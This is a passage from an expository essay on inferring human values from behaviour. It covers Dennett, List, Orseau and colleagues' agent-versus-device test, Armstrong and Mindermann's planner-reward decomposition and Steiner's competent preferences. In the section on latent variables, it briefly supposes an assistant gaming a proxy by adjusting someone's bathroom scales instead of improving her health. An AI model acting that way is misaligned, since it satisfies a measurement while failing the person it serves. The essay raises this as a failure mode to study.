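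Churchland's argument is stronger against the idea that each desire corresponds to a distinct brain state. In *True Believers*, Dennett separates this idea from the claim that people's behaviour has a pattern, which he considers beyond doubt. He considers a matching pattern in the brain plausible but unproven. Tümkaya (2022) replies to objections to eliminativism in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*. But even if neuroscientists never find a brain state for each desire, a learner could find desires in what people do.

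### Agency at a higher level

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List argues that physics is the wrong level at which to look for agency. Quantum mechanics has no term for unemployment either, but unemployment can still be real, and economists and sociologists are the people to ask about it. List argues that whether people have goals is likewise a question for the scientists who study human behaviour, whose best explanations treat people as agents. According to the *Introduction* to a collection on levels of explanation, most philosophers of explanation now accept more generally that the best explanation need not be at the most fundamental level.

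List holds that we have good reason to treat something as real if our best explanations depend on it and it is compatible with the rest of science. He imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. Both drivers do so. A physical account of the two journeys would be enormously complicated, and it would not show what they had in common: each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there.

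List has a further argument for such explanations, which does not depend on scientists having limited minds. He defines a cause as something that makes a systematic difference to the result. Suppose a woman takes a strawberry because she wants it. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still wanted the strawberry, she would still have taken it. If she had not wanted it, she would have left it. Her want made the difference, not the exact state of her neurons, and this would be just as true for a Martian.

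List also gives a mathematical reason not to expect a formula that turns particles into wants. Such a formula would have to describe, for example, the set of all physical states in which somebody wants a strawberry. If there are infinitely many possible physical states, there are uncountably many sets of them, too many to include in a numbered list. A language such as English or that of physics has only countably many finite expressions, so almost every set of physical states has no finite description in the language of physics. This makes the lack of a formula for wants unsurprising, but it does not prove that none exists, because the properties that interest scientists are not sets chosen at random. Temperature in a gas, for instance, has a short physical definition.

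Value inference also doesn't depend on whether physics rules out choice. The softmax rule gives a woman an 88 per cent chance of taking the strawberry and a 12 per cent chance of taking the biscuit, but if physics is deterministic, only one of these can happen. List argues that determinism can hold at one level and fail at another. Suppose 100 different arrangements of particles all count as the same psychological state, and 88 of them lead to the strawberry and 12 to the biscuit. Her psychological state then leaves both options open, even though each arrangement fixes what she will do. Critics say both options seem open only because we don't know how the particles are arranged. List disagrees, but a learner can use the 88 per cent figure either way.

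List says his case for agency is provisional. He would have to withdraw his conclusion if the best explanations of human behaviour stopped treating people as agents. A more accurate model alone would not require him to do so, because it might predict each of two taxi journeys without explaining what they had in common.

### Taylor and Steiner on models without wants

The AI alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Charlie Steiner discussed online whether a model of people could leave out what they want. Taylor noted that people build models of people. If humans were only complicated thermostats, she argued, none of them would write a book about how thermostats work. She concluded that a model of humans that can explain its own existence has to treat at least some humans as agents.

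Steiner asked about a microscopic model that reproduces everything people do without attributing goals to them. Taylor accepted that, with enough computing power, such a model would also reproduce the way people build models. She claimed only that no human could use physics to predict that humans would invent physics. Dennett had made a similar concession to his audience in Oxford.

Steiner then suggested a model that needs far less computation. In it, several psychological parts together fill the role of "wants". They support or oppose each other depending on the situation, so no single part represents a want.

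Taylor replied that this might work for predicting yourself but not for predicting somebody cleverer. Anyone can predict that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen player. Few people can predict his moves, and a model that had to work them out mechanically would need to play as well as he does. Someone who knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good at chess can predict the win without predicting the moves. Taylor accepted that Kasparov's past results would support the same prediction, but pointed out that this would be statistics, not a mechanical model of how he plays.

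Taylor's example shows that goals are very useful to a predictor with less skill or computing power than the person it is predicting, but not that every accurate model must contain them. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the rules define winning and everyone knows Kasparov is trying to win. Value inference requires finding out what somebody wants, which is much harder without such rules.

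Steiner's example shows that a model can be psychological without having a part for each want. This counters the argument that the evidence favours models with a separate component for wanting, but it does not show that wants are unreal. By Dennett's test, a want can be a pattern in what all the parts do together, just as the cells in Conway's Game of Life can together play chess although no single cell does.

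This reply does not refute Steiner's main point. He agreed that humans want things in the ordinary sense, meaning that "wanting" belongs to a useful family of models, but he denied that any one of those models is the correct one. If parts of a person conflict, several summaries of what the person wants may work about equally well.

### Several patterns that are equally real

Dennett reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well over many years, and when they disagree, neither is right more often than the other. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or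 lobster. A close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown, but only by using details that both observers deliberately left out of their accounts.

Dennett says that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs, and an observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds. He still considers an account wrong if its defenders can save it only with absurd additions, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates and so did not think the gun was loaded.

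The woman who eats both fruit and crisps could be a less dramatic case. On one account, she wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to temptation. On another, she wants tasty food but sometimes holds back because people are watching. Suppose that over 1,000 choices between two foods, the accounts agree 900 times and are right in 850 of those cases, and that each is right in 50 of the 100 cases where they disagree. Each then predicts 90 per cent of her choices correctly. If each account takes 20 bits to state, stating it and correcting its errors takes about 489 bits, compared with 1,000 for the full list of choices. Both patterns are therefore real by Dennett's test. But the first account gives an assistant a reason to keep crisps out of her kitchen, and the second gives it a reason to buy more.

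A learner might find that the health account predicts her choices in the morning and the taste account predicts them in the evening. Combining the two accounts would improve its predictions, but would not show whether her morning or evening choices reflected what she really valued.

Dennett's earlier view that such rivals hardly matter in practice is some comfort. To support it, he borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. Similarly, years of observation should rule out any account of a woman that has little in common with the best one. But the two accounts of her eating agree nine times out of ten, and they could go on disagreeing about the rest however long the learner watched. Ella and the fruit-eater are invented, so they show that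 such rivals are possible, not that they are common.

The problem also remains on List's view. He holds that no level is privileged in general, so two levels that assign a person different values could both be legitimate. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz describe his levels as a preordered class, which allows for two levels where neither is finer than the other. A learner therefore can't always settle a disagreement between levels by choosing the more detailed one.

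If a person's behaviour contains a pattern of wanting, her values do not disappear when a finer model leaves them out, and a designer can build a learner that looks for them. But her behaviour can contain more than one real pattern, and the values can differ between them. To choose between the two accounts of the fruit-eater, the designer therefore needs some standard other than whether the pattern is real.

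## Whether simplicity or efficiency picks out one level

When two accounts of what a woman wants both describe real patterns in her behaviour, a learner's designer might hope to choose between them with a neutral rule. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, because scientists use it to choose between theories that fit the same data. If the learner always took the simplest account, its designer would not need an opinion about what the woman really values. A related rule is to take the most efficient account, the one that predicts best for its length or running time.

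### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two kinds of description that a learner can compare. A device description is a rule that gives a system's next action from what it has sensed and done so far. An agent description specifies a goal, and the learner works out which actions would best achieve it.

The learner doesn't know the right goal or rule in advance, so it averages over many of each. For every goal on its list, it calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system had that goal. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior probability of each goal, is $M_g$. The same calculation for rules gives $M_d$. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on agents and devices, so Bayes' rule gives

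$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Knowing that a system is entirely mechanical doesn't settle whether it is simpler to describe by its mechanism or by its goal. A falling stone is simpler to describe by its mechanism, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is simpler to describe as wanting to win, because its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

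Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some proportion of mistakes. The device descriptions were rules for reacting to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right along an empty corridor, only the magenta balloon lies that way, and the triangle moves right ten more times. Under the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, the probability of these moves is 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device, so the learner becomes 87 per cent confident that the triangle is an agent. The agent description does better because the goal already implies the direction, whereas a learner using device descriptions has to work out from the moves which of four directions the rule specifies.

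The experiments gave these results:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The method can recognise a goal that the triangle pursues badly, which is encouraging for applying it to people. But the formula only compares the two descriptions, so the learner still favoured one of them at 12 to 1 for the random walk, even though neither predicted it well.

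In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the learner chose the device description. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list, so the learner couldn't choose it.

The results also depend on what the designer allows an agent to do. In one test, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned back for the green one. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds for the same path favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. The allowance is sensible because people often change their minds, but it came from the researchers' knowledge of people, not from a rule about simplicity.

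*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues used only small gridworlds, and tries a related approach in more complex environments. A larger environment would make the test harder, but someone would still have to choose which goals and rules to include.

### Including every goal and every rule

To avoid choosing a list by hand, the learner could include every rule that a computer can follow. Under a Solomonoff prior, a rule whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Orseau and colleagues consider using this prior for devices and for goals. A learner with this prior learns very well, but the difference between agents and devices becomes much less clear.

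The difficulty is that each kind of description can imitate the other. A device program can contain a planner, which is a piece of code that takes a goal and works out the best action. If the planner takes $c$ bits, any agent description has a matching device description that is only $c$ bits longer. In the other direction, a goal can simply be to do whatever a certain rule dictates. If stating the goal this way takes $c'$ extra bits, then

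$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g \quad\text{and}\quad M_g \ge 2^{-c'} M_d.$$

However long the learner watches, the odds can't go above $2^{c}$ to 1 in favor of an agent or $2^{c'}$ to 1 in favor of a device. Both limits depend on the programming language the learner uses to measure length.

For example, suppose it takes 100 bits to state a woman's goals and 200 bits to write a planner, and no shorter rule reproduces her behaviour. The agent description takes 100 bits and the device description takes 300, so the odds eventually favour an agent by $2^{200}$ to 1. In a language where planning is a built-in command that takes 2 bits, the odds favour an agent by only 4 to 1. The agent description is shorter in both languages because Orseau and colleagues don't count the planner as part of it. If they did, the two descriptions would be equally long.

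McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) reach a more general result about imitation in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They allow an observer to attribute both a goal and beliefs to a system, even if the beliefs are false. For any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the only optimal choice. In one such combination, the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. For example, a woman who takes a strawberry at four o'clock might believe that taking a biscuit instead would end any chance of achieving her goal.

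That isn't a useful explanation, as McGregor and colleagues agree. But their result, which they prove in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), means that if every goal and belief is allowed, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent. They present this as a challenge to methods like Orseau and colleagues'. The gridworld method avoids the problem by using only four goals. To avoid it in general, a learner needs some way to rank explanations, which McGregor and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet provide. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute.

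### Charging for time

The speed prior is an attempt to account for such limits by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. A device program can then no longer include a slow planner with almost no penalty, which makes the two kinds of description easier to tell apart. But the planning in an agent description still adds no penalty, while every step of a device's calculation does, so almost everything may look like an agent.

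Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, which counts its length twice. They offer this as an example and don't derive the factor of 2, but the choice of factor can determine which description is favored. Suppose that a goal takes 30 bits to state, and that the best device description takes 50 bits, including the penalty for time. Without the correction, the agent description is favored by 20 bits, or about a million to one. With the correction, the agent description takes 60 bits, and the device description is favored by about a thousand to one. With a factor of 1.5, the agent description is favored again, by 32 to 1.

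A designer could try to choose the multiplier that gives sensible answers for stones, thermostats and people. That might produce a useful tool, but the designer would be fitting the rule to the judgements about agency it was supposed to replace.

### Checking whether beliefs and actions fit together

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that doesn't compare predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They assume that an observer already knows how a system works physically. The observer then tries to match each of the system's internal states to a belief about the world, subject to two conditions. When the system receives new information, its next internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Its action must be the best one for that belief and the goal the observer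 attributes to it.

In their example, a machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its confidence that a hidden condition holds. If the number is 0.5, the first of two possible signals raises it to about 0.65, exactly as Bayes' rule requires under the model they attribute to the machine. The machine changes its action when the number passes about 0.12, where the best action also changes.

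The beliefs can be false. Someone who walks to a closed café because she thinks it is open could pass the test, as long as she updates that belief correctly. Many physical states can correspond to one belief, so the test shows which physical details an observer can ignore.

This test has an advantage over comparing predictions in that learning more about the mechanism doesn't count against the goal, since the observer knows the whole mechanism from the start. But no real person would pass, because Biehl and Virgo require exact updating and optimal action, and their definition excludes approximate reasoning. Alice, who put off her paper until the last day, would fail unless the observer gave her strange goals or beliefs that made the delay optimal. Even a system that passes can have several consistent interpretations, which the test doesn't rank.

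Both tests also require someone to have already chosen the system's boundary, inputs and outputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such choices are arbitrary and that whether something counts as an agent always depends on them. People rarely disagree about the boundary of a person's body, so for value inference the choice of inputs and outputs matters more, as with the pilot's reflexive blow.

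### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Suppose we have already decided to describe a woman as an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that simplicity still doesn't help a learner find out what she wants, even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

In their terms, her behaviour is a policy $\pi$, and a split of it consists of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. The split fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

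Many splits fit, and three are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three degenerate because they explain her behaviour but give no useful information about her.

| Planner | Reward | An assistant that maximised the reward would |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make sure that she keeps doing exactly what she does now |
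| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make sure that she does something else |
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Have no reason to do anything |

Suppose the woman takes a strawberry every afternoon but sometimes forgets her medicine. All three splits predict this behaviour perfectly, but they imply different values. With a perfect planner, she wanted to forget the medicine whenever she did. With a perfectly perverse planner, she hates strawberries but fails every day to avoid them. With a fixed planner, she doesn't care about either.

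An assistant that assumes nothing about her planner can't even choose a safe compromise. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss. Such results are common in machine learning, and researchers usually avoid them by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely.

### Why simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate splits

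Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue that no split that fits can be much simpler than the woman's policy, because running the planner on the reward recovers the policy and takes only a short extra instruction. Each degenerate split can be produced from the policy with another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does", so it is about as simple as a split that fits can be.

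If the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long and the extra instruction takes 100 bits, a degenerate split takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Suppose a reasonable split, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, takes 1,000,500 bits. A learner that halves a split's probability for each extra bit would then favour the degenerate one by at least $2^{400}$ to 1.

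The 500-bit figure is invented, and the argument depends on whether a reasonable split needs extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann think it does, because the split has to specify how far each choice is a mistake. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable split would have to specify how much of each price came from bias and how much came from liking the product.

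People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A split that matches one person's judgement therefore contains information about that person as well as about the woman. This is good evidence that a reasonable split is complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is more complicated than a degenerate one.

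A critic objected online that the same argument would rule out using simplicity in physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but one could instead start with an empty universe and add a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic also pointed out that a reasonable split might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The degenerate splits would then be slightly longer, since they add an instruction to the shortest program.

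The critic is right that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled this out, but their result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it in any reasonable split produces a new split that predicts the same behaviour and needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The original might be a few bits simpler in one language, but the reversed split might be simpler in a language whose built-in planner minimises its objective. An assistant therefore can't safely rely on simplicity to choose between them.

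The choice of language matters for the degenerate splits too. One could invent a language in which the program for the reasonable split is just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which simple operations like reversing a sign have short programs. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem. But anyone designing a language to favour the reasonable split would already need to know that split.

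Penalizing running time doesn't solve the problem either. The fixed planner takes no longer to run than the woman's policy, because it ignores the reward. The perfect planner looks slower, since it has to check the reward for every available action, and each check involves running her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann remove most of this extra time by having the planner first check whether the reward is just "do whatever this policy does". If it is, the planner runs the policy once.

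Some people have suggested making the planner and the reward about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate splits, but a learner could still use the fixed planner in some situations and the perfect planner in the rest. That split would spread the complexity more evenly without getting any closer to what the person wants.

### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that value inference is impossible. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner can't derive them from behaviour alone.

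A designer could exclude the degenerate splits with very little information, by specifying that people have some preferences and are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly perverse. But other splits, almost as bad, would remain. In an online discussion of the result, a commenter gave the example of someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. A learner could reject any reward function that rates the stabbing above the sandwich. The commenter expected that a reasonable number of such examples would leave few dangerous reward functions.

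Armstrong replied that so many would remain that adding enough examples would amount to specifying the right reward function by hand. Neither of them showed how many examples a learner would need, which depends on how well it generalises from them. Settling this part of the disagreement would require evidence that nobody had yet collected.

Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward and a planner that achieves it effectively, but admitted that this tends to pick out things that are useful for many purposes instead of what the person ultimately wants. A learner that assumes people are good at getting what they want can also go badly wrong. If human actions were making a terrible future more likely for reasons nobody understood, it might infer that people wanted that future.

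*Supervised Reward Inference* accepts that simplicity isn't enough and gets the missing information from labelled examples. This moves the normative assumptions into the labels, because whoever writes them has to decide which of a person's choices were mistakes.

### Looking inside the person

A learner could also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who calls instead of folding. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

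If we could read her mind as a computer program, we might be able to tell what she wants. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half suggests that she wants the money. A program that estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half suggests that she wants him to win. But this relies on labels such as "chance of winning" meaning what they appear to mean, and a brain doesn't have such labels.

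Even a complete wiring diagram doesn't show which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. Suppose a diagram shows two boxes that feed into a third, which selects actions. We could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels. We could also draw the boundaries differently, so that "beliefs" and "preferences" are only wires and the third box does all the processing. That version may even be simpler, because specifying where each box begins and ends takes less information. To exclude it, we need further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

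In some cases, knowing an agent's whole algorithm does not determine its values. Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, when it goes back to the first. The agent may want to press the first button and be forced to stop by the switch, it may want to press the second and need the switch to let it, or the switch may change what it wants.

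The heroin injection raises a similar question. A learner could know everything about the drug's effect on a woman's brain and still have to decide whether it changed her values or overrode them. Most people would give more weight to what she wanted beforehand, especially if she hadn't agreed to the injection. Their reasons include views about consent and self-control that aren't part of a description of her neurons.

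Access to a person's brain is still useful. It could show, for example, that someone had forgotten a password or had never noticed the ice on a road. Once a learner has assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, it can test them against much more evidence from a brain than from behaviour. Whether a few assumptions would be enough depends on how separate beliefs and preferences are in real brains, which nobody can work out from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

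Separating goals from methods often makes behaviour easier to describe, which is one reason for optimism. In ice hockey, the teams change ends after the first period. Someone who describes each team as trying to score in the opponent's goal only needs to update which goal that is, while someone with a list of how each player moves around the rink has to revise all of it. This suggests that efficient models of people may often contain goals, though simplicity doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

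### Competent preferences

A proposal by Charlie Steiner relies on this kind of efficiency. He calls a preference competent if treating a person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting what they do across a wide range of situations. Someone who reliably chooses two bananas over one has a competent preference for two. A preference is much less competent if the person's answer depends on how the question is worded or which argument they heard first.

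A learner could score each model of a person by the number of bits it saves in predicting them, minus the number of bits needed to state the model, and then use the preferences in the highest-scoring model. That model doesn't have to explain everything. Steiner compares it to the ideal gas law, which describes the behavior of many gases under ordinary conditions without mentioning the particles of fundamental physics.

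This score alone wouldn't stop values from disappearing, because the mechanism model in the earlier description-length example would eventually beat the goal model. Steiner therefore considers only models shaped like agents, which excludes the mechanism model before scoring begins. He says he can't yet define this set precisely. The models must also reflect human limitations. Otherwise, a learner could infer that people prefer cancer because nobody has taken the physically possible actions that would cure every case.

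Restricting the learner to models of humans as agents does not stop the inferred values from changing either. Suppose one such model of a woman takes 20 bits to state and predicts 90 per cent of her choices between two options, while another takes 100 bits and predicts 93 per cent. The larger model scores higher after about 780 choices. If the two models assign her different values, the learner's estimate of what she wants will then change.

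Competence also has little to do with importance. A man may be very consistent when he trades small sums of money and much less consistent about how to treat his children, but he probably cares more about his children. Competent preferences can also conflict. Somebody may want both to eat bacon and to stay slim, and both preferences may help predict what they do. The two accounts of the woman who eats fruit and crisps would get the same score, so this method couldn't choose between them.

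This approach works best when nearly all the evidence supports the same interpretation. Steiner describes trainers who rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from a pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into small pieces to earn more fish. Supposing that the trainers wanted a clean pool makes their behaviour much easier to predict than supposing that they wanted a pool full of shredded rubbish. A learner that recognised only such clear cases would avoid some serious mistakes, but this would not help it when people's preferences are mixed.

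Steiner himself doubts that efficiency picks out the human way of understanding people. People may think in terms of beliefs and desires because it saves effort, but other ways of thinking could save as much. The psychological models that people use have changed over history, so at least that much variation is possible. Churchland's complaint that people explain each other hardly any better than Sophocles did strengthens this doubt. If everyday psychology has changed while its success has stayed about the same, its success can't explain why people now use the modern version.

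A learner with a different memory and far more computing power might settle on an efficient model of people that no human would recognise. The model could contain things that work like desires but divide them up differently, so that what counted as satisfying a desire in the model would seem irrelevant to the person. Steiner concludes that the learner would also need information from people about how they understand one another.

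## Which level value inference should target

Efficiency doesn't determine which description of a person a designer should use, so the designer has to decide where to look for values on other grounds. Economists and alignment researchers have suggested at least five places to look, which we can compare using one example. A woman eats a packet of crisps at nine every evening and says she wants to eat better. An assistant that orders her groceries has to decide whether to buy crisps. It has full records of what she eats and says, and it could study her brain if that would help.

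### Her choices

If her values are whatever her choices reveal, she prefers crisps to fruit in the evening, and the assistant should buy crisps. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains that it treats a preference as a function from the state of a person and the world to a decision. Economists don't need to know what happens inside the function, so they can model what people buy without knowing why.

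AI developers often work in a similar way. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, they train models on people's rankings and comparisons, or on preferences generated by a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that researchers mostly study how much these methods improve specific skills, rather than how closely the results match specific values.

A better model of the woman might explain why she chose the crisps, but it can't change the fact that she chose them. She also gives something up when she makes a choice, which she doesn't have to do to say that she wants to eat better. And an assistant that overrides her choices needs a theory of what she really wants, which could be wrong.

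Sotala's main objection is that people have conflicting desires, including desires about their desires. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Sotala also describes an experiment in which children could point to a tray with five treats or one with two, knowing they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats and so got two. A learner that relied on choices alone would infer that they preferred fewer treats.

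A defender of revealed preference can reply that the learner should look at more choices. Suppose the woman does her own shopping one Sunday and leaves the crisps on the shelf, then walks to the corner shop for a packet every night that week. Her choice on Sunday also reveals a preference, so the learner needs a rule for weighing the two. If it counts choices, it will favour crisps seven to one, only because a week has more evenings than shopping trips.

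Choices also give little guidance when circumstances change. Sotala's example is American law, which once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Judging that requires knowing why people wanted to control their land. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling crisps that are as healthy as fruit. An assistant that knows only what the woman chose in the past can't tell whether they would satisfy her wish to eat better.

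*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems should target not preferences but standards suited to their social roles, which stakeholders would negotiate. A standard for grocery assistants might be to order what the customer asks for and remind her of any goal she has mentioned. An assistant could handle most weeks' shopping this way without determining what she values. The approach helps less with ambitious value learning, where the system has to act in situations for which nobody has negotiated a standard.

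### Her own mental models

Stuart Armstrong looks for values in the small models that people use when they compare options. When the woman thinks about her evening, she imagines the taste of crisps and not much else. When she thinks about her health, she imagines herself in ten years' time. Armstrong uses the term "partial preference" for a judgement, made within one such model, that one option is better than another. The woman has at least two partial preferences, because she judges that crisps make for a nicer evening than an apple and that ten years of eating well would be better than ten years of crisps.

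Charlie Steiner summarises Armstrong's method in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. The learner collects a person's partial preferences and sorts them into levels, with preferences about the world at the bottom and meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) above them. It then combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level, and ends with a utility function over entire histories of the world. In its introduction to an interview with Armstrong, the Future of Life Institute (2019) describes this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis.

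This approach uses evidence that behaviour alone can't provide. The woman who eats crisps because she thinks they are worth it may behave exactly like the woman who eats them against her better judgement, but they have different thoughts about it. A detailed model of a person's brain could also help the learner work out which mental model that person was using. The learner would keep that mental model even if it predicted badly, because the aim is to find the model the person has, not the best model of them.

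Combining partial preferences is difficult, though. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* allows for preferences that go round in a circle, such as thinking that Australian cities get nicer as one travels clockwise around the coast. The woman might prefer crisps to an apple for the taste, an apple to nothing because she is hungry, and nothing to crisps for the sake of her health. No set of scores can satisfy all three preferences. One simple compromise is to try to make each preferred option one point better than its rival and minimise the squared errors:

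$$(u_c-u_a-1)^2+(u_a-u_n-1)^2+w\,(u_n-u_c-1)^2.$$

Here $u_c$, $u_a$ and $u_n$ are the scores for crisps, the apple and nothing, and $w$ is the weight on the comparison about health. The best solution is

$$u_c-u_a \;=\; u_a-u_n \;=\; \frac{1-w}{1+2w}.$$

With $w=1$, all three options tie. With $w=0.5$, crisps come first and going hungry comes last. With $w=2$, the order reverses, and the assistant stops buying crisps. It also concludes that she would rather go hungry than eat an apple, which is the opposite of what she thinks. So the result depends on the weights, and in Armstrong's scheme her meta-preferences would help to set them.

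Steiner likes the proposal more than most but thinks too many of its parts are designed by hand. He compares it to early image recognition, where researchers designed by hand the features that programs looked for, and larger models with few such features eventually did better. He also thinks the hardest work is in the first step, because the learner must already be good at interpreting people to find out which mental model a person used. And he worries about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI system acted on them.

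Steiner adds that human values appear only in a "narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics. A learner trained only to predict will tend to move below that zone. A commenter objected that he wanted his body to stay healthy, which is a biological fact, and wanted there to be a large population of happy people, which is a statistical one. Steiner replied that he meant the language in which people state their values. Someone who wants to be healthy doesn't specify what each of their cells should be doing. With today's technology, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to preserve their organs might choose the same treatment. In future, the first might happily replace an organ with a machine, while the second would refuse.

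The same commenter suggested a practical way to find out what a person means. The learner would list every reasonable generalisation of what she has said, construct cases where they conflict, and ask her about those cases. For example, it could ask the woman whether she would still want to give up crisps if they were as healthy as fruit. This is a good method for groceries because she can easily imagine both options. Steiner doubts that it would work for questions about the distant future, where people contradict themselves and haven't had enough time to think.

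Armstrong later worked on extending concepts to new situations. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives two examples: "mass" after the discovery of special relativity, and "hot dog" when someone invents a new combination of sausage and bread. "Eating better" may also need to be extended once healthy crisps are on sale.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth claims more generally that people's values are functions of the variables in their own models of the world. Many of these variables are latent, meaning that people can't observe them directly. The woman cares about her health, for example, but sees only signs of it, such as her weight and how tired she feels. An assistant that aimed to improve those signs could adjust her bathroom scales without making her any healthier. To give her what she wants, it has to find whatever in the world corresponds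 to "health" in her model.

Sometimes nothing in the world matches what a person wants. If someone wants to eat better to clear "toxins" from her body, and those toxins don't exist, an assistant can't give her exactly what she wants. It could try to help with whatever made her worry about toxins, such as headaches, but it would have to guess that she would accept this as a substitute. Wentworth's claim therefore makes clear what a learner should look for but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

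### Learning about her own values

The woman may not know her own values either. Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about what they value, and revise their beliefs about their values much as they revise other beliefs. In their example, they eat escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoy them and conclude that escamoles are good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate. They raise it again when they hear that escamoles are healthy. Finally, they reason that people are naturally averse to putting insects in their mouths, so the disgust is weak evidence of what they value.

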